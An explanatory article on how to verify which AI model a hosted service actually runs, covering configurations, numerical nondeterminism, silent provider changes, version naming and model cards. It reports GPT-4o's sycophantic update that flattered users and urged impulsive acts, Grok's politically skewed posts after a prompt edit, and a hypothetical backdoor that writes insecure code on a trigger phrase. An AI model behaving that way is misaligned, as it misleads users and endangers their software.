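# Verifying the identity of a deployed AI model when its weights, training data and software keep changing

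## What a deployed AI model consists of and what it means to identify it

Verifying the identity of a deployed AI model means establishing which model answers requests to a service, and whether it is still the model that somebody earlier tested, bought or approved. The problem comes up mainly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which take in text and produce text. Few users run these models themselves. Instead, an organisation called the provider runs the model on its own machines and offers customers an endpoint, which is a network address and a model name to which they send requests. The provider returns an answer and charges for it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of such services, describes this interface as the customer's only view of what the provider served.

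A verifier is anyone who tries to find out more than that, such as a customer, a researcher repeating an experiment, an auditor or a regulator. Ordinary software can often be verified quickly with a hash, a short value that a standard procedure computes from a file. For practical purposes, the hash changes whenever any bit of the file changes, so two people who get the same hash have the same file. A customer of a hosted model has no file to hash. It also isn't obvious which file that would be, because the model's name covers several parts, and the provider can replace most of them without changing the name.

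### One request, from model name to answer

Suppose a policyholder types "Does my policy cover flood damage?" into an insurer's chat window. The insurer's software sends the question and a model name to a provider's endpoint.

A router reads the name and picks the machines that will answer. Its choice can depend on the customer's region, the type of account or how busy the machines are, and a provider may use it to try out a new version on a fraction of users. It can also pass the request to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) in front of the model. Requests that they flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and said it affected fewer than 5% of sessions. According to its developer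 guide, a response in which the switch occurs contains a marker, but later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the second model without one, so a program that checks only for the marker can miss them. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs which model served each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* documents.

Before the question reaches the model, software adds other text to it. Some of this text is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions such as "answer only from the policy documents". More comes from retrieval, in which the software searches a store of documents and adds the results. In the scheme of Zhou and colleagues, the application's developer, here the insurer, controls this step, while the provider controls the model, the serving software and the interface. The insurer and the provider can therefore each change what the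 policyholder reads, as can any reseller between them.

A chat template then joins the instructions, the documents, the question and any earlier turns into one long string, with markers that show where each begins. A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. These steps can change the model's output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the template of Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so test runs that went past midnight fed the model different tokens once the date changed. This made outputs diverge on up to 37.60% of prompts between machines that would otherwise have agreed, a difference that anyone unaware of the date change would have attributed to the hardware.

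A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the neural network computes. The network uses multiplication and addition to turn the incoming tokens into a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that would better continue the text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of examples, changes the weights, but the provider doesn't have to rename the resulting model.

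The same weights can also come in different precisions. Storing or computing them with fewer bits is called quantization. A model of 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the weights are rounded heavily. Quantization shifts the scores slightly, which can change the answers.

To choose a token, the software first converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a setting called temperature. If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1, then "Yes" gets a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of these values (about −0.31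 for 73%), which give a verifier much more information than the text does. Two other settings limit the candidates. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then draws one of the remaining tokens at random, and reusing a number called the seed makes the draw repeatable. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

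Customers do not always control these settings. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Amazon's cloud service page for the model, allows only a temperature of 1.0, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Defaults can also change without the customer noticing. The guide warns that the default effort level is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2, so a request that omits the setting runs one level higher after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. The request still succeeds, and only its cost, speed and results change.

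Filters may check the finished answer and block or replace it before the policyholder sees anything. All of this runs on serving software, which groups requests from many customers and processes them together, and on hardware, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Both affect the arithmetic in surprisingly troublesome ways.

Together, these parts make up a configuration. Which of them count as "the model" depends partly on what one wants to know. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), which studies how to check a provider's computation, defines a specification by architecture, weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes everything that may materially affect the behaviour under test, including system prompts, retrieval, tools, filters and routing. The wider definition is the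 right one for claims about safety, because a service's refusal to help with malware may depend more on its classifiers than on its weights.

### Three things that "the same model" can mean

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos products show why it can be hard to say whether two deployed models are the same. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the previous pair in the same way. However, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports from Anthropic's table that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of the safeguards. Whether Fable and Mythos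 are one model or two depends on which of three questions one is asking.

Two services can be the same in three senses. They can use the same files, compute the same mathematical function from a sequence of tokens to a set of scores, or give the same distribution of answers, meaning that each possible answer to a request is as likely from one as from the other. People tend to confuse these senses, but simple cases show that two services can be the same in one sense and different in another.

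A deployed model can compute a different function even when its stored files are unchanged. Suppose a provider stores the original 16-bit file, but its serving software rounds the weights to 4 bits while loading them into memory. An inspector who hashes the file on disk will get the right value, even though the model answering customers uses the rounded weights.

Different weight files can define the same function. For example, if a network's middle layer has two units, swapping their order in the file, along with the weights that connect them to the layers on either side, leaves every score the same apart from rounding. The file's hash, however, changes completely.

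Two services can compute the same function and still give different answers. Suppose both run identical weights at identical precision, one at temperature 0 and the other at temperature 1. In the example above, the first always answers "Yes", and the second answers "No" about a quarter of the time. Fable and Mythos also fit this case, but they differ in their safeguards rather than temperature.

Doubling both the temperature T and every score s that a network produces leaves exp(s/T) exactly the same, so nobody who reads the answers could tell that the scores and the weights behind them have changed.

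The last case is harmless, but a similar one could do harm. Somebody could fine-tune a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. On test questions without the phrase, its answers might match the original model's. Any claim that two models have the same output distribution applies only to some range of requests, and a verifier who has sampled a thousand requests has learned little about the rest.

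Zhou and colleagues build this into a definition of what a customer is owed. Let M\* be the model in the contract and S the function that actually serves requests. For every request x in an agreed workload, they require

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) and M\*(x) are the distributions of complete outputs, including any hidden reasoning, D is a measure of distance between distributions that the parties agree on, and ε is an allowance for harmless numerical differences. This is the distributional sense of sameness with its loose ends in plain view, since somebody has to choose the workload, the distance and the allowance. A customer also cannot check the condition from a single answer, because one draw says next to nothing about a distribution.

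Which sense matters depends on what the verifier needs. A regulator that approved a particular set of weights would naturally compare the files. A customer who paid for full precision and suspects they are getting a cheaper variant cares about the function. Most tests, however, measure answers, and for their results matching files are neither necessary nor enough.

### What a model name refers to

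Even once "same" has been defined, a verifier needs a way to get from a name to the thing it names. Ristea and Mavroudis define terms for this. An identifier is a handle, such as a version number or a model name. A resolution is a procedure that leads from the identifier to a particular configuration, called its referent. An identifier i under a resolution r is stable over a context C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. The context might be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. For example, a model name might be stable for American customers during one week in May, but unstable over the whole of May or between America and Europe.

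Computing uses many kinds of identifier, which stay stable for different reasons. Several examples below come from Git, the system most programmers use to record the history of their code.

| Identifier | What it leads to | What keeps it stable |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit hash | One exact state of the code | Construction: the hash comes from the content |
| Git tag | A state that someone has marked, such as a release | Convention: people can move or delete tags |
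| Git branch | The newest commit on a line of work | Nothing: it exists in order to move |
| Package name and version | A published piece of software | The rules of the registry that lists it |
| Digital Object Identifier (DOI) | A document or other object | Contracts and the upkeep of a central registry |
| Hosted model name | Whatever configuration the provider assembles for the request | The provider's word |

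If an auditor reports a flaw in a program with a certain hash (top row), anyone with a copy can compute its hash and see whether the report applies to it. The program's author cannot interfere with this check, and it works just as well ten years later. A hosted name (bottom row) only tells the network where to deliver a request. Some names are aliases, which the provider may point at new weights at any time. Others are dated versions, which the provider says will keep the same model, but this promise need not cover the filters, serving software or hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis found that even OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a code meant to identify the configuration behind each response, kept changing under dated names. Skelton (2026), writing for DigitalOcean, a hosting company with its own services to sell, says in *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* that platforms change weights,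 quantization levels, serving software and hardware to stay competitive, while keeping the endpoint's name the same.

Whether a claim about a model is true is a separate question from whether it is tied to a particular system. Saying that a hosted model has some property implies both that somebody found the property when evaluating a configuration and that later users of the name will reach that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim *bound* if its identifier is stable over the context in which people will rely on it, and *unbound* otherwise. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a service refuses 98% of requests for malware, and a second team measures 80% in June. If the claim is bound, either one of them made a mistake or they measured differently. If it is unbound, the system may also have changed in between, and users can't tell from the name whether it did. The auditor may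 have been right about a system that nobody can now find. Binding also doesn't make a claim correct, since a careless audit of a program with a known hash can produce a bound claim that is wrong.

The weak spot in this account is the word "materially". Ristea and Mavroudis hold that a resolution fails when one identifier leads to more than one *materially* different configuration, but they do not say how large a difference must be to count as material. Under a strict reading, hardly any hosted name would be stable for even a minute, because the grouping of requests changes with the traffic, while a loose reading might let a quantized copy pass as the original. The definition by Zhou and colleagues uses a numerical allowance, ε, but it has the same problem because someone still has to set the value.

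### Why looking inside does not settle the matter

A reader of ordinary source code can often work out what a program will do, but nobody can yet work out from the weights alone how a large model will answer the full range of requests it will meet. Researchers can trace what some parts of a network respond to, but even a verifier who knows they have the right weights file has to rely on tests to learn how the model behaves. The link between test results and a particular configuration matters so much because, if it is lost, the verifier can't recover the findings by inspecting the weights.

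Most verifiers do not have the file. A bank or hospital may run a model in an environment it controls or audits, but the user of a public endpoint sees only the model's answers, any metadata the provider chooses to attach, and public documentation. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, customers or application developers could implement 20 on their own. The other 30, which include every cryptographic or hardware-based method, need the provider's participation.

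The verifier's remaining option is to compare answers, but an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, when its output should not be random.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. When it computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. When it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4), it rounds 100.8 to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model computes many long sums of products for every token.

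Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, attributes the change in order from one run to the next mainly to changes in batch size. A batch is the group of requests that the server processes together, and the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, which no customer can see or control. Many people had instead blamed the parallel cores of a GPU, which may finish their shares of the work in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same bits every time. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, other requests can also affect which sub-networks a token gets to use, as Karvonen and colleagues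 explain.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The two candidates had nearly equal scores, and a tiny rounding error was enough to swap their order. The differences then grew because the model chooses each token based on the preceding text. When the team used software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, so the batches had caused the variation.

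Different hardware also adds variation. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the company's standard routines at 32-bit precision. None gave identical bits on all three. Where two GPUs' results differed, 88–99% of the output numbers were different, but by at most a few millionths of the output's scale. Differences that small rarely change a token. At the commonly used 16-bit precision, which is coarser, hardware differences often change tokens, enough to affect benchmark scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size under greedy decoding. As Cooper and colleagues summarise the results, accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, varied by up to 9%, and answer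 length by up to 9,000 tokens. The outputs of models that reason at length before answering diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens. The contest set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers can move the score that far. Still, a tester who saw such a drop between April and May could easily conclude that the provider had swapped the model.

Whether an answer has changed is weak evidence of whether the model has changed, because an unchanged model can give different answers and many models would open a biography of Feynman with the same date of birth. Before comparing outputs, a verifier needs to measure how much the claimed model's outputs vary when the model is unchanged. The more kinds of hardware and software this measurement has to cover, the more real changes can go undetected. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted honest runs of the open model Qwen3-30B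 on two types of GPU as normal, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to distinguish from the effects of rounding.

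## How models have changed while their names stayed the same

Providers have altered almost every part of a configuration without renaming the model. They announced some changes in advance, made others on purpose without telling customers, and caused others by accident. The cases below are well documented because the provider eventually explained what had happened. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to how often such changes occur. The measurements across many endpoints, discussed later, are a better guide.

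### Changes that providers announced

The Chinese company DeepSeek regularly reuses old names for new models and discloses the changes. According to its *Change Log* (2026), the name deepseek-chat referred to eleven successive models between May 2024 and April 2026. Customers who left the name in their code got each new model automatically.

Some of these updates are large. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview version of V4 Flash. It kept the architecture and size but redid the post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, rose from 40 to 50. That put it ahead of the larger V4 Pro, which scored 44. In September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

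DeepSeek planned to do the same with V4 Pro and then backed down. According to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, DeepSeek announced on 9 September that requests for V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price, until V4.1 Pro came out. The next day it postponed the switch to 14 September, and on 11 September it said it would keep offering V4 Pro on the same billing terms. DeepSeek attributed the reversal to user demand in its change log. However, its release note for V4.1 Flash still included the cancelled redirection in November (DeepSeek, 2026), so a customer who read only that note would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was answering.

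DeepSeek had defended the plan in an email to customers, saying that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro on all key metrics, including performance, cost and speed (lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*). The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) collected objections from developers. One, who ran education software, had to repeat a content-safety review whenever the underlying model changed, because each upgrade altered how closely the system followed its safety instructions. A better average score wouldn't remove the need for that review, which concerned one particular behaviour. DeepSeek had also already replaced the preview version of V4 Pro under the same name on 13 August, so anyone who had tested V4 Pro before then had lost the model they tested.

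As described earlier, Anthropic routes flagged Claude Fable 5 requests to another model, an announced change that happens one request at a time. At first, that model was always Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists Opus 5 for biology and for some work on developing language models, and Opus 4.8 only for offensive cybersecurity. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal for flagged requests unless they turn switching on.

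Even an announced switch can make test results hard to interpret. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score recorded under Fable's name would partly or wholly measure Opus's performance.

### Deliberate changes without notice

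In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with an unannounced training update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. Training makes a model more likely to produce answers that reward signals score highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

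OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. During the rollout and the rollback, two people could have used different models under that name at the same time.

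OpenAI's checks before launch had mostly looked good. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later promised to announce even subtle updates. Four days from rollout to rollback is fast, but the change was easy to spot because it showed up in ordinary conversation and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

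At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models but, unlike with the switch to Opus, gave users no sign of it. Fortune (2026) found the policy in the system card, the long document that Anthropic publishes about a model. The model still responded, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model had failed or Anthropic had limited it. After an outcry, the company apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) recorded on 11 June in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

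Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, changed in May 2025 without xAI's approval, according to the company. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the system prompt of the bot that replies to posts. The edit instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. The posts were public, so people noticed quickly, and xAI published an explanation on 16 May. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its code review but, as Neowin (2025) notes, did not disclose who was responsible. xAI had given the same explanation in February, according to The Decoder (2025), after Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

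After the May incident, xAI put Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised stricter review and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can read the prompts xAI says it uses, but they can't confirm from GitHub that the running bot uses the same text. The prompt is also only one component of the system. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the language model and said the update had been live for 16 hours.

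### Accidents in the serving software

Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 lasted much longer, and the company did not know their cause for most of that time. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, attributes them entirely to infrastructure bugs.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that accepted much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

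Another bug, which began on 25 August, corrupted token generation on one type of chip. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The remaining bug surfaced in late August 2025, when Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code for choosing the next token and removed a workaround from December 2024. The workaround had addressed a mismatch in precision. Some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Removing the workaround exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. In the flood-insurance example, the fault would have removed "Yes", which had a 73% probability, and left "No". It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools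 were on, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September. The rollout to Amazon's service was still pending. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

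An outside tester would have struggled too. At a rate of 0.8%, a tester who sent 100 independent requests had only about a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and the answer might have looked normal. On Google Cloud, the routing bug affected fewer than one request in 250,000. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the faults, which were in the surrounding software.

### Why providers keep the old name

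Speed is the best reason for changing a model without renaming it. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt change would have done little good if each user had first had to select a new model. Anthropic also cited speed in defence of its hidden safeguard, in a post reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. People can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, with fewer false positives, and ready sooner. Speed also affected the visible safeguards, which Anthropic said at the launch it had tuned conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly".

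Staged release is another safety practice that makes a model's identity harder to establish. OpenAI tries new versions on a small number of users, and Anthropic deploys changes to small "canary" groups first. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from a bad update, but during the trial one name refers to two configurations.

Cost and capacity also affect which model runs under a given name and how it is served. In off-peak hours, DeepSeek charged 4 yuan per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash and 13.5 for V4 Pro, according to IT之家, and DeepSeek says the new model lets it serve more users at lower cost. Redirecting a retired name also keeps customers' software working. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips to get enough capacity. Each family needs its own optimisations, so bugs like those of August 2025 can arise in more places. The company says it never lowers quality because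 of demand, time of day or server load, but customers cannot check this directly. Comparisons of Kimi K2 services have found that vendors hosting the same open model can differ.

Most of these are reasons to act quickly or to keep old software running, and neither requires secrecy. A provider can redirect a model name to another version and still state in each response which version answered. Only the argument for the hidden safeguard depends on users not knowing, and Anthropic gave it up within days.

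### Why complaints are weak evidence

User complaints are an unreliable way to detect a change in a model, because people also complain when nothing has changed. Suppose a million people use a model every day and one in a thousand gets a run of bad answers by chance. Each day, a thousand people would then have good reason to think the model had got worse. If their reports spread, others will start to read their own ordinary failures the same way. People also move on to harder tasks as they come to trust a model, and then see it fail more often. Users noticed Anthropic's bugs before its tests detected them, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports of August 2025 from normal variation in feedback.

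Users can also notice a real decline but mistake its cause. In early 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported that it had got worse. The models themselves had not changed, but Anthropic eventually found three other causes, each affecting different users at different times. It had changed the default reasoning effort, and in April it added an instruction to be less wordy, which it withdrew four days later because it hurt code quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes the third cause, a bug in a change made on 26 March. The change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept clearing it on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

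A lack of complaints proves little, because a model that flatters people, as GPT-4o did, may well get fewer complaints than one that corrects them.

Records make a complaint about a changed model much more useful. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which the model uses software such as a file editor. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first, InfoQ (2026) reports. Anthropic's own tests had missed the faults, partly because its staff used different builds of the tool and partly because the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Laurenzo's files could show that the behaviour had changed, but not whether the change came from the model or from the prompt and software around it.

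## Reading the provider's records: version names, model cards and response metadata

A verifier can start for free by finding out what kind of name the endpoint uses, following the provider's change log and saving the response metadata that most people's software discards. These checks catch changes that the provider announces. DeepSeek's customers, for instance, could have learned from its change log that deepseek-chat had moved to a new model. But the checks rely on the provider being honest and careful, so they cannot expose a substitution that it wants to hide.

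### What aliases and dated versions promise

OpenAI calls a fixed version a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, says that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that performance and behaviour remain consistent. Older snapshots have a date in their names, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. For GPT-6 Astra, the list of snapshots and aliases has a single entry, gpt-6-astra, and a customer can't tell from the list whether that name might later point to a different version. OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" for chat-latest, a name that follows whatever model ChatGPT is using, so the word doesn't guarantee that a version is fixed. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026.

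Anthropic deliberately stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, earlier models have a dated version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and a shorter alias, claude-sonnet-4-5, that points to the most recent dated version. The newer name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format as that alias but refers to a fixed version, whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, so the promise would not have covered the bugs of August 2025, which were all in the serving infrastructure.

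Google makes the most cautious promise of the three, saying that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". It also offers preview models, experimental models and "latest" aliases, which it points to the new model with every release.

| Kind of name | Example | What the provider promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, dated snapshot | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Consistent performance and behaviour |
| OpenAI, moving name | chat-latest | Regular updates to match ChatGPT |
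| Anthropic, 4.6 generation onwards | claude-sonnet-4-6 | The same weights and configuration, but not the same router, classifiers or sampling logic |
| Anthropic, alias for an earlier model | claude-sonnet-4-5 | The most recent dated version |
| Google, stable | gemini-3.6-flash | A specific model that usually doesn't change |
| Google, latest | gemini-flash-latest | The newest release, with two weeks' notice by email of breaking changes |

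A provider can change the service around a model without changing the model's name, even when the name includes a date. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI made transparent backgrounds available in its image generator under both the undated name and the dated one, gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how well they understood images, without changing their names. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, since the bug had affected any scores from those three days.

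Verifiers who have to use an alias can sometimes look up which model it points to. Anthropic's *Ein Modell abrufen*, a German edition of its technical reference, describes a separate query that takes an alias and returns the full model ID. OpenAI's model list doesn't show which models its aliases point to, according to a user of its developer forum in *More detailed information about models*. The model name returned with each answer may still show this.

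### What happens when a version retires

Providers eventually retire fixed versions. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI commits to giving at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. After the shutdown date, requests no longer reach the model, although some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

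For a verifier, an error is better than the redirection DeepSeek used for V4 Flash, because nobody can mistake an error message for the old model. Either way, the old test can't be repeated. A researcher whose 2025 paper used o3-2025-04-16 has until 11 December 2026 to collect more answers from that model.

Retiring a model can also leave the status of its alias unclear. OpenAI's June 2026 notice lists gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 but not the shorter gpt-5-mini. A customer using the dated version asked in a post on the company's forum, *Clarification needed*, whether the short name would keep working. If it does, it will have to point to a different model.

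### Model cards and system cards

Verifiers can learn almost nothing about what a model is like from its version name, so they turn to model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Each model would come with a short document giving its version and date, intended uses, training and evaluation data, known limitations, and test results broken down by groups such as age or skin type. The problem of successive versions already arose in one of their examples, which covered two versions of a tool for detecting toxic comments.

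The large AI companies publish system cards, which are often much longer than model cards and cover safeguards as well as the model. They are the best public record of which dangers a company tested for and what it found before release. They are less useful for establishing identity, because their descriptions of training data can be too general to distinguish one generation of models from another. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes the training data as a diverse mix of public internet material, data from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI had used almost the same sentence months earlier for o3 and o4-mini. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores companies on disclosure, gave that earlier statement zero for explaining how the company acquired its data.

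To connect a model card to a running service, a verifier would need the exact version of the training data, a list of later updates, and the serving configuration, including precision, system prompt and filters. Cards usually leave these out. Even a complete card would describe the model at only one moment. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name in both ChatGPT and its service for developers on 28 May 2026. Even accurate test results from before that date needed to be checked again.

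In the most recent broad survey of disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each discloses. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, since the researchers changed the questions and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for several of them.

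The individual answers matter more here than the average. All 13 companies publish a change log, but six have no published protocol for versioning and retiring models: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. DeepSeek's customers can therefore read about each change, but they don't know in advance what is supposed to stay the same under a given model name. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size, its architecture and the models it derives from. Eight disclosed none of the five training data properties the index covers, which include size and languages. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests.

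These scores measure whether a company published something, so a company could score well with false statements. They are also a year old and cover older models. For OpenAI, the index scored o3, which the company is about to shut down.

### Bills of materials for AI

Model cards are meant for human readers and have no standard format, so a program can't reliably compare two of them. A bill of materials lists a product's components in a format that programs can read. Software companies use these lists to find, for example, which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. Two widely used formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. An entry can give a model's name, version, supplier and file hashes, and link the model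 to its training datasets and parent models.

A model's bill of materials is much easier to write than to check. Suppose a hospital buys a model whose bill of materials lists a weights file, a parent model, and version 3 of a set of medical records used in fine-tuning. If the hospital has the weights file, it can compute the file's hash and compare it with the listed one, which a customer of a hosted model can't do without the file. But the hospital can't tell from the file whether the supplier used version 3 of the records or version 2. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a list that leaves out a second set of records looks just as complete. A digital signature would show who issued the list and that nobody had altered it since, but the list could still have been wrong when the supplier signed it.

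Companies would also have to disclose more. Only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index revealed which models their flagship model depended on, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

Precise entries are still worth demanding because an audit, a lawsuit or a leaked file could show that an entry such as "version 3" was false. It is almost impossible to disprove a vague statement about "diverse datasets".

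### OpenAI's system_fingerprint

Response metadata is attached to a particular answer, unlike cards and bills of materials, which describe a model in general. The most detailed example is OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced each response. According to *Chat*, part of OpenAI's technical reference, customers can use it with the seed to notice backend changes that might affect whether outputs repeat.

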